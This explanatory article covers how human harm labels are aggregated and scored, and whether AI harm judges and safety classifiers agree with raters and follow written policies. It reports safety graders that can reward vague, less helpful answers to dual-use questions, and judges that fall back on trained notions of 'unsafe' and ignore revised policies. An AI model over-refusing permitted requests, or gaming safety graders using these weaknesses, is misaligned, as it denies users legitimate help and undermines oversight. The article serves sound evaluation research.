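# Human disagreement about harm and the limits of AI harm judges

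## How harm labels are made and how agreement is scored

An AI harm judge is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that reads a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and judges whether it is harmful. AI developers rely on these judges because chatbots produce far more text than people can read. To check a judge, its developers ask human raters to label a sample of the same text and count how often the judge agrees with them.

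Raters often disagree, especially on borderline text. For example, a question about medication doses might or might not come from someone in danger. Raters also disagree about dual-use content, meaning information with both legitimate and harmful uses. Someone has to combine the raters' answers into one label before the AI judge can be marked right or wrong. What the judge's score means depends largely on how they combine the answers and which statistic they report.

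### What judges are for

Benchmarks are the most visible use of automated judges. A safety benchmark tests a chatbot with a fixed set of prompts, or with a procedure for generating conversations, and a judge counts how often the chatbot does harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares automated judges on the same answers, from chatbots that look up documents before replying. LlamaGuard and WildGuard, two widely used safety classifiers, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce). The other two pairings of safety judges reached only 0.47 and 0.48. The broad trends mostly held when averaged over many samples, so a benchmark can probably compare chatbots sensibly even though its verdicts on single answers are unreliable.

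A judge can also work as a filter, blocking or flagging text on its way to or from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a written policy defining what counts as unsafe, along with the content to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Older classifiers never saw the policy and had to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

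In training, the judge's score becomes a reward, a number the model is trained to increase. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. One grader gives each response a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. Suppose a chatbot could answer a dual-use question in detail, with *h* = 0.9, or vaguely, with *h* = 0.6. If the safety grader gives the detailed answer 0.5 and the vague one 1, the rewards are 0.45 and 0.6, and training favours the vague answer. If it gives both answers 1, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, and training favours the detailed answer. The grader's verdict on a borderline answer can therefore change how the model handles similar questions afterwards.

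The intermediate safety scores represent low-severity policy violations, not how many people would object. When Yuan and colleagues evaluated the trained models, they required a label of "safe" or "unsafe" even for borderline cases.

### From a rating question to a reference label

In an invented conversation, a user writes that he keeps locking himself out and asks how to open a cheap door lock without the key. The chatbot explains what a pick and a tension wrench do, gives the steps in general terms, and adds that opening other people's locks is a crime. A rater must decide whether the response is unsafe.

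Raters are supposed to answer by applying a written policy, which here might define a response as unsafe if it would materially help someone commit a crime. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, includes a typical instruction: "do not apply your personal preference or a generic safety rule". When an image is ambiguous, the rater still gives the yes-or-no answer that best fits the policy text and records the ambiguity only in a short note.

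Suppose five raters read the lock conversation and two of them call it unsafe. Those two think even general steps would help a burglar, while the other three think any hobbyist's book contains the same information. The unsafe share, the fraction of raters who call the item unsafe, is 0.4. But the developers want a reference label, a single answer they can score the judge against.

The simplest way to get a single label is a majority vote. If three of five raters call a conversation safe and two call it harmful, the dataset records it as "safe", just as it would if all five had agreed. Some teams discard contested items instead. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses votes from language models rather than people, and drops items where the models reach no majority or where their confident consensus contradicts the original label. This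 makes the dataset cleaner but also easier to classify.

Adjudication sends the disputed items to somebody else for a decision. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three commercial language models labelled a large pool of conversations first, and the 12,327 that remained in dispute went to human raters, who worked from strict definitions and model examples. People in that pipeline adjudicated only the cases that the machines could not settle. The procedure in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests that include images, is more elaborate:

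1. Two of five raters label each item separately, and a language model labels it as well.
2. If there is a dispute, a sixth person, the lead adjudicator, proposes an answer, and so does a second language model.
3. The three raters who have not yet labelled the item compare the two proposals, without knowing who wrote which, and vote.

Or the developers can ask a specialist, perhaps a locksmith for the lock question, for an expert label, often called a gold label. If the locksmith thinks the description would let a beginner open most cheap locks in a few minutes, the conversation is labeled "unsafe" despite the three-to-two vote. OpenAI tests gpt-oss-safeguard against these labels, which it calls a golden set, and counts the model as accurate on an item only if it matches the golden label under every policy supplied.

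Whichever method they use, most developers end up with one label per item and lose the 0.4. A few datasets keep every rater's answer. One of them is DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that large, deliberately varied groups of people rated for safety.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two labellers give the same answer. Its weakness is that two labellers who both say "safe" nearly all the time will match nearly all the time, even if neither reads the text. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

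κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rates of "safe" and "unsafe". The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that maximum that the two labellers reach.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. For example, a rater and the judge label the same 100 conversations, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They both say "safe" on 84 conversations and both say "unsafe" on 4, so raw agreement is 88%. By chance, both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33.

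Now keep the 12 disagreements but draw the conversations from a pool in which half are unsafe.

| Pool | Both "safe" | Judge alone "unsafe" | Rater alone "unsafe" | Both "unsafe" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 84 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Half unsafe | 44 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

In the mostly safe pool, a program that always printed "safe" would match the rater on 90 conversations, two more than the judge did, but its kappa would be 0. The judge found only 4 of the 10 conversations that the rater called unsafe. A harm judge is meant to find such conversations, but the 88% agreement doesn't show that this one missed most of them.

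Medical researchers have long known that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, 52 of them a "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues hypothetically split the 53 matches evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest reporting agreement for each label separately, which in the real data was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

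Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox", as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, and some regard it as a defect of the measure. A fair reading is that a low kappa on lopsided data means there is little evidence that the judge can tell the rare label from the common one, but it does not prove that the judge can't.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked a language model called Command-A whether responses to requests for advice in fields such as finance were refusals, and repeated the question with the responses in six languages. Its answers matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two sets of labels, was 0.00 because almost every answer was "no". The researchers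 recommend publishing both the percentage and alpha. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs behind descriptions of kappa values, such as "fair" or "substantial", somewhat arbitrary, so those words deserve less weight than the values themselves.

### The same gap in a counselling benchmark

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in the role of mental-health counsellor. A language model plays a client and steers the conversation towards a harmful reply over up to ten turns. The judge, GPT-4o mini, then rates severity from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 or higher counts as harmful, although the judge's instructions describe a 2 as "Minimal Concern".

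To validate the judge, two domain experts independently marked 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The judge matched rater A on 86.8% of items with a kappa of 0.327, and rater B on 80.0% with a kappa of 0.387. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, reproduce both results.

| Rater | Both "harmful" | Judge alone "harmful" | Rater alone "harmful" | Neither | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
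|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 86.8% | 80.4% | 0.327 |
| B | 63 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 80.0% | 67.4% | 0.387 |

Most dialogues in this benchmark are labeled "harmful", as expected in a benchmark built to find harm. By the judge's count, the full procedure succeeded in 91% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the chatbot. Rater A called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, and the judge used the label almost as often, so the two would have matched about 80% of the time by chance. Rater B used the label less, which lowered chance agreement, so the judge's kappa was higher with rater B than with rater A even though its raw agreement was lower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge matched the raters on 86.7% of comparisons, practically the same as the raw agreement with rater A here, but with a kappa of 0.71.

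Lee and colleagues describe these results as strong alignment but, in the same passage, rate the kappas as "fair". The sample is too small to settle which description is right. Rater A labeled only nine dialogues not harmful, and the judge agreed on four of them. If it had agreed on two more, kappa would have been 0.49.

Lee and colleagues also excluded items that an expert rated neutral from the calculation, nine of the 100 for rater A and ten for rater B. The judge could not return a neutral verdict, since every severity score falls on one side of the cut-off or the other. So the 86.8% describes agreement only on dialogues that rater A felt able to decide. Counting neutral verdicts as mismatches would lower the figures to 79% and 72%, which is harsh because no answer from the judge could match a neutral verdict. But the neutral items were probably the hard ones, so excluding them probably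 overstates the judge's agreement with the experts. *IndicSafe* (2026) instead keeps "ambiguous" as a label and uses a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

### When the raters split

The two experts disagreed with each other too. Lee and colleagues also scored the judge on the 86 dialogues where neither rater was neutral, using a stricter reference that counted a dialogue as harmful only if both raters did. Their percentages imply that both raters said "harmful" on 62 of these dialogues and that at least one said "not harmful" on the other 24. Rater A gave only nine "not harmful" verdicts in all and rater B gave 23, so they must have disagreed on at least 16 of the 86 dialogues, which puts their agreement at 81% or less. The judge therefore agreed with rater A more often than rater B did.

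It is hard to say whether that makes it a good judge. If the raters split, what does the score compare the judge with?

Some researchers think an agreement score compares the judge with fallible people, and that the rate at which people agree with each other sets a ceiling on the score any judge could reach against their labels. Others hold that a written policy or a qualified expert settles the right label, so a split vote only shows that some raters were wrong, and a judge could do better than the average rater. A third group thinks that some contested cases have no single right label, so a judge should reproduce the split.

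## The view that human agreement sets the ceiling

Harm can't be measured directly, so the evidence that a judge is right about a conversation is that people who read it gave the same answer. Suppose two raters agree with each other on 80% of conversations, and the judge agrees with each of them on 80%. The judge's disagreements with the raters then look like the raters' disagreements with each other. On this view, nobody can show that a judge does better than this, and 95% agreement would require it to predict the raters' mistakes, such as those they make when tired.

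There is also a practical argument for this view. The usual alternative to an AI judge is another human rater. If developers replace a rater with the judge and agreement stays the same, they have lost nothing they could have measured, and they can label far more text.

### Where the view appears

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of this view from language-processing research. Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement between human annotators (raters) "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim treated average agreement as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin's claim is about what a test can show, while Ormandjieva and colleagues' is about how good a classifier can be. The first claim could be true and the second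 false, because a judge might be better than any test built from human labels could show. None of the papers cited a source for the view, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature-search service could find one.

Researchers who validate harm judges mostly use human agreement as a pass mark, which is a weaker claim than that it sets the ceiling. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked three people and two language models to score 80 samples of chatbots' reasoning and answers under twenty safety principles. The judges' kappa with the people was 0.74 on the answers, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.68, so they concluded that the judges were a reliable proxy for human judgment. *EUDAIMONIA* draws a similar conclusion, although its judge falls slightly short of the human level, at 0.71 against 0.76. A second study in the same paper breaks the results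 down by type of behaviour. People agreed with each other 90% of the time on whether a chatbot's praise was excessive, but the judge agreed with them 70% of the time, so a judge can be near the human level on average and well below it on one kind of harm.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) also ranks general-purpose judges against human agreement, an average kappa of 0.801 between people over 1,994 items, which it calls "human-level" performance. Treating human agreement as a ceiling can also excuse a weak result. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that a classifier of users' messages had a kappa of 0.20 to 0.40 with the human consensus across three tasks. The paper calls this fair agreement "against that ceiling", meaning the kappa of 0.51 among the three annotators.

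### If no answer is the right one

The height of the ceiling depends on why people disagree. Suppose first that no fact makes a borderline conversation safe or unsafe, and people simply label it differently. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) formalises this by treating each label as a random draw, where *p* is the probability that a person from the population gives a positive label. For harm, *p* is the share of the population that would call the conversation unsafe.

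A judge that answers "unsafe" matches a random rater with probability *p*, and a judge that answers "safe" matches with probability 1 − *p*. The best fixed answer therefore matches at the larger of the two, max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Two random raters agree if both say "unsafe" or both say "safe", which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For three conversations with unsafe shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the figures are:

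| Unsafe share | Best fixed answer | How often it matches a random rater | How often two random raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Unsafe | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | Unsafe | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | Either | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | 66.7% | 61.3% |

The judge does better than the raters because it always sides with the majority, while each rater is sometimes in the minority. Its advantage is largest, at 12.5 points, when raters split 75 to 25, and disappears when they are unanimous or evenly divided. A judge that answered at random in the same proportions as the raters would lose this advantage and drop to 61.3%.

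No judge can match a single random rater more than 66.7% of the time on these conversations, unless it knows something about who the rater is. But this ceiling changes if the developers build the reference label differently. If they score the same judge against the majority vote of five raters, it matches 99% of the time on the first conversation, 68% on the second and 50% on the third, for an average of 72.5%. With a very large panel, the average would be 83.3% and could go no higher, because the vote on the evenly split conversation is a coin toss. Since the ceiling depends on how the labels were made, a developer who quotes one should say how many raters contributed to each label.

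*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculates such a ceiling for a model that predicts how safe a street looks to people. The model's target is the average rating of each image. The highest correlation any model could reach with that average is the square root of the average's reliability, where reliability is roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels. The paper puts the ceiling at 0.737, which implies a reliability of about 0.54. A perfect model would therefore correlate more strongly with the panel's average than a second panel's average would. A single rating is much noisier, with a reliability of 0.138, so the ceiling would fall to 0.37 if each image had only one rating.

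### If there is a right answer

Suppose that each conversation really is either safe or unsafe, and that each rater is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. A perfect judge agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, which is 80% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with each rater 74% of the time.

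Raters agree with each other 68% of the time. A judge that agrees with them at the same rate is right 80% of the time, which makes it as accurate as a single rater. A more accurate judge can agree with the raters more often than they agree with each other.

Combining raters raises the ceiling again. A majority of five such raters is right 94.2% of the time, so a perfect judge scores 94.2% against the majority label. A judge as accurate as a single rater scores 76.5%.

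*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compared an automated judge with four people who rated the same 168 images. The judge's kappa with the majority of the four was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. But a majority rating varies less than one person's ratings, so some of that lead would appear even if the judge were no better than the people. In the paper's fairer comparison, the judge's kappa with each person was 0.53 to 0.58, and the average kappa between people was 0.53. This supports the paper's conclusion that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't show that the judge could not improve.

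*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which tests language models as judges on twenty tasks, estimates its upper bounds from the average agreement between one person and the combined answer of all the people. The paper warns that a model may exceed these bounds because they are estimates and subject to error. But a model could exceed them even if the estimates were exact. In the example, a rater agrees 81.4% of the time with the majority of a panel of five that includes that rater, while the perfect judge agrees with it 94.2% of the time.

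*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, works backwards from agreement to accuracy. Its annotators chose among three labels, and pairs of them agreed 71.7% of the time. If wrong answers fall evenly on the other two labels, a typical annotator must be right about 83.9% of the time. The model matched the annotators 60.3% of the time, which implies that it was right 68.9% of the time. The paper reports this as 82.1% of the "human reliability ceiling". The adjustment is sensible, but 83.9% is the accuracy of a typical annotator. The calculation limits how often a model can match one annotator, but it allows a model to be right more than 83.9% of the time.

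Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a more general version that does not require independent mistakes. They assume that if one rater is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. Two raters then agree at least as often as they are both right, and they are both right with probability at least the product of their accuracies. The average rater's accuracy can therefore be no higher than the square root of the average agreement. For agreement of 68%, that gives 82.5%, just above the true accuracy of 80%. This upper bound applies only to the accuracy of the raters.

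Under a second assumption, described below, Xu and colleagues show that a model's true accuracy is at least its score against the majority label. If that score is higher than the upper bound on the raters' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average rater. The strict form of the test also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the bound to 86.3% for the panel of five. A judge would have to be right about 91% of the time to pass, so the test is cautious. Xu and colleagues applied it to published models for classifying sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and some passed with high probability.

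### Systems that beat the raters

Boguslav and Cohen also looked for real systems that scored above the agreement between the people who labelled their data. They found 20, in six papers, on tasks such as picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings from trials. The median agreement between people was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. Because they were looking for counterexamples, the count doesn't show how common such systems are. The two scores are also often different statistics. Most of the papers scored the system by F1, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, while agreement between people is often reported as kappa. The two match only when agreement by chance is close to zero.

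Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided that problem by using simulations, which let them score annotators and model on the same statistic. Two simulated annotators followed the same rule, under which a higher number on an item made them more likely to answer "yes". Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from all of them. The model and both annotators then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67. The model scored higher because, as with the three conversations in the table, it gives the likelier answer every time, while the annotators sometimes give the other one.

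In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how far the two annotators differed in strictness, how consistent both were, how heavily both relied on a variable hidden from the model, and whether the model's answers were noisy. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. This happened even with annotators who differed slightly in strictness and agreed at a kappa of 0.61, a more typical level for published datasets, when the hidden variable had only a small influence. Larger differences in strictness widened the model's lead, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In all eight exceptions the annotators relied on the hidden variable, and in seven the model's answers were also noisy.

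These results prove that a model can exceed the supposed ceiling, which is enough for Richie and colleagues to refute it as a general rule. The results are weaker evidence about any particular harm judge, because the simulated model learned from the same two annotators who later tested it and had most of the information they had. A language model working from a written policy may miss considerations that raters take for granted, such as how a threat sounds to the person who receives it, which would make it more like the eight exceptions.

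Richie and colleagues accept that agreement between annotators predicts model performance, even though it doesn't limit it. Across runs of their first simulation, agreement and model scores had a correlation of 0.48. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports the same pattern with real labels. Five people labelled each conversation turn, and a language-model judge matched their most common answer more often when more of them agreed. On a yes-or-no question, all five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the judge matched them on 93% of those. A developer who repeatedly sees low agreement alongside low scores could easily conclude that the low agreement limited the scores.

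Mistaking human agreement for a ceiling can lead researchers to set datasets aside too early. Richie and colleagues point to SimLex-999, a well-known dataset of word similarities, whose creators collected new human ratings partly because systems had already reached the level of human agreement on older datasets. If systems could have exceeded that level, the older ratings still had some use.

The most careful defence of ceilings calculates the limit from how much labels vary instead of from raw agreement. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the error that no model could avoid when predicting people's emotion labels. It makes the estimate from half of each item's annotators and scores the model against the other half, so that the same labelling noise doesn't affect both. If a classifier beats the estimated limit by more than the margin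 of error, a fixed rule treats the result as a sign that the estimate is too low, test labels have leaked, or the two calculations don't match. The rule never allows the conclusion that the model is superhuman. That is the right response for a limit like the 66.7% above, because no model can beat a correctly calculated limit on fresh labels. If the same rule were applied to plain agreement between raters, it would raise false alarms about good judges.

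### When raters share a mistake

The 94.2% figure for a majority of five depends on raters making mistakes independently. Suppose 10 of every 100 conversations contain a slang term for a drug, and none of the raters knows the term. Every rater wrongly calls these conversations safe. On the other 90, each rater is still right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| | Independent mistakes only | Ten shared mistakes per 100 |
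|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 72% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 71.2% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Score of a judge that is always right | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Score of a judge that makes only the shared mistake | – | 94.8% |

The raters have become less accurate, but they agree more. The perfect judge recognises the slang, calls the ten conversations unsafe, and loses a point on each. A judge that doesn't know the slang makes the same mistake as the raters and scores ten points higher than the perfect judge. A judge trained on these raters' labels would probably be the second kind, because it would learn from them that the slang is harmless.

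The test that Xu and colleagues propose also fails here. Its second assumption is that when the majority label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the wrong one. The judge that misses the slang breaks this assumption, and its score of 94.8% overstates its true accuracy of 90%. The perfect judge satisfies the assumption but scores 84.8%, below this panel's strict bound of 87.7%. The test would therefore certify the worse judge as better than the average rater and fail to certify the perfect one.

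Adding more raters of the same kind makes the problem worse. With a very large panel, the independent mistakes cancel out but the shared ones remain, so the perfect judge would score 90% and the judge that repeats the raters' shared mistake would score 100%. To tell which judge is better, the developers would need a way to establish the right label that doesn't depend on these raters' votes.

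## The view that a written policy or an expert settles the label

A written policy could provide that label. On this view, "harmful" means "breaks this policy", much as football's rules define "offside". If the policy prohibits helping people buy drugs, the ten conversations with the slang term are unsafe, even if a thousand raters missed the term.

On this view, most disagreement arises because raters misread the policy, forget an exception or lack a fact that the answer depends on. Developers can resolve it by writing clearer rules, training the raters, sending disputes to an adjudicator or asking a specialist. In the lock conversation, the locksmith can supply the missing fact, and the policy's writers can add a sentence on whether information found in any hobbyist's book counts as material help. After that, either the two raters who said "unsafe" or the three who said "safe" are wrong.

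On this view, accuracy is simply the share of conversations on which the judge applies the policy correctly. Poor labels still limit what a developer can measure, but the limit comes from the labelling process, and a better process raises it.

### Asking raters to apply one belief

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own opinions, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. A social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Disagreement in a prescriptive dataset suggests that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

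Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each person labelled every post as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
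| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking raters for an objective answer did not by itself reduce disagreement. The group with only a short definition disagreed as much as the group giving personal opinions, and mostly about the same posts. The detailed guidelines did reduce disagreement, without making raters much stricter or more lenient overall. The published figures imply that raters called about 17% of posts hateful with the guidelines and about 20% without them.

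If each post has one right label and raters make independent mistakes, 73.9% agreement means that a typical rater is right about 85% of the time, and 93.7% agreement means about 97%. A perfect judge's score against one rater would also rise from about 85% to about 97%. This is good evidence that vague instructions cause some of the limits on judges' scores. But the experiment covered only one kind of harm, and guidelines that handle a type of post badly would lead everyone to the same bad label.

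### Estimating who is wrong without an answer key

Statisticians have a method for finding the right label when nobody has recorded it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer is unavailable. Each item has one hidden true label, and each rater has their own error rates. For harm labels, these are how often the rater misses an unsafe conversation and how often the rater flags a safe one. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a software version for crowd labels, alternates between steps 2 and 3 below:

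1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. From those labels, estimate each rater's error rates and the share of conversations that are unsafe.
3. From those estimates, calculate the probability that each conversation is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method estimates that 20% of conversations are unsafe. The three raters who called the lock conversation safe each catch 60% of unsafe conversations and correctly label 90% of safe ones. The two who called it unsafe each catch 90% and correctly label 95%. If the conversation is unsafe, the probability of these five votes is 0.4³ × 0.9², or 0.052. If it is safe, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.05², or 0.0018. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an 88% chance that the conversation is unsafe, despite the three-to-two vote for "safe".

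The method can therefore overrule a majority without an expert. But it assumes that a true label exists and, in its standard form, that raters make mistakes independently. If every rater misses the slang, it will rate those conversations as almost certainly safe. If two raters have a stricter standard than the other three, it can only treat the difference as error.

### Whether careful readers of one policy agree

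Unlike guidelines for spotting hate speech, which cover one subject, a policy for a general-purpose chatbot covers thousands, and its rules can conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh it against other principles in a borderline case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) concludes that raters had too much discretion in two widely used datasets of human preferences.

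Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how consistently AI graders apply OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its chatbots' behaviour. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for a short story that makes teenage shoplifting look exciting and has no moral. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full Model Spec and decided whether chatbots' responses complied. The three pairs of graders agreed on 68%, 72% and 77% of the 5,000 responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three graders was 0.42.

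Claude was stricter than o3, flagging 48% of the responses to o3's 36%, but strictness explains only part of their disagreement. The published rates imply that o3 alone flagged about 10% of the responses and Claude alone flagged about 23%. If the two differed only in strictness, Claude would have flagged everything that o3 flagged.

In one request, a parent asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. Given the same rule about factual accuracy, o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from differing interpretations rather than oversights.

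The requests were designed to be difficult, so agreement on everyday ones is probably higher, and trained people might agree more than these graders did. Still, the disagreement had large effects. Among the requests on which OpenAI's own models differed most, all five models broke the rules 9.7% of the time if a violation required objections from a majority of graders, and 49.4% if it required only one.

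Other studies have also found that judges often disagree about how to apply written rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which scores chatbots against their developers' own specifications, reports a kappa of 0.152 between one human annotator and a Claude judge. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave five open models 56 rules adapted from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. Unanimity among five is a demanding test, because five judges who each independently misread a rule 13% of the time would fail to agree unanimously about half the time. Many of the rules are also much vaguer than a typical harm policy. The rule that the chatbot should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" was among the worst, with dissent on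 more than 85% of conversations.

### Whether judges follow the policy they receive

Even when a policy is clear, the judge applying it has already learned from its training what "unsafe" usually means. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models and three specialised safety models as judges. Professional annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each prompt, and the original policy classed high-severity prompts on five topics as unsafe. Because those records were separate from the policy, the researchers could change the policy and work out the new correct labels without asking anyone to judge the prompts again.

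One revised policy made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five topics unsafe, so that even a request for self-harm support resources broke the rules. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts, but they changed 5% on average. With no policy, they matched the original labels about as well as they did with the original policy. A judge that ignores the policy can therefore still get a good accuracy score, as long as the policy resembles what the judge learned in training.

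Most of the judges could follow an unusual instruction when it didn't conflict with that training. When told to treat only ball sports as unsafe, most labelled texts about sport and school subjects almost perfectly. The researchers then rewrote the harm policies to sort prompts into categories 1 and 2 without mentioning safety, and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. This supports the explanation that the judges could interpret the revised policies but still applied a trained idea of "unsafe".

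However, changing more verdicts doesn't guarantee changing the right ones. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the two labels, so guessing scores 50%.

| Policy | Prompts, "safe/unsafe" | Prompts, "1/2" | Responses, "safe/unsafe" | Responses, "1/2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
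| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The neutral categories restored the judges' accuracy on prompts under the first revised policy. Under the stricter policy, they barely helped with prompts and reduced accuracy on responses to the level of guessing, so developers can't rely on relabelling. Most of the 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow unusual policies better.

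Judges do respond to some changes of policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small commercial models records of what AI agents had done, along with a strict or a lenient version of the same policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". This result probably differs from that of Alloula and colleagues because a lenient policy moves the threshold on a scale the judge already uses, while declaring all self-harm content safe directly contradicts the judge's training.

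The four models also changed some verdicts when Weng and colleagues reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. The rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into a section at the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no flips beyond the variation between runs, which suggests that better models may not have this fault.

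### Rewriting the policy

People who hold this view can accept these results and reply that the next version of the policy can settle each ambiguity once someone finds it. If graders disagree about whether leaving out evolution makes a curriculum inaccurate, OpenAI can add a sentence that answers the question. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between graders to find rules that need a sharper definition or more examples.

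He and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that borrows from how American agencies refine vague laws. One model judges the same conversations under 12 strategies for reading a rule, such as a narrow reading of its words or a broad reading of its purpose. Another model then rewrites the rule to reduce disagreement among the 12 readings. The rewritten rules made verdicts on 5,000 real conversations significantly more consistent. Telling all five judges to use the same reading strategy, without changing the rules, also helped on the five most disputed rules, although for some rules only a few strategies worked.

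Consistency alone is too weak a goal, because a rule that approved every response would produce perfect agreement. The formula from He and colleagues therefore allows a penalty for undesirable rewrites, such as those that stray far from the original text. But when two rewrites are equally consistent and equally close to the original, someone still has to decide which one the developers meant.

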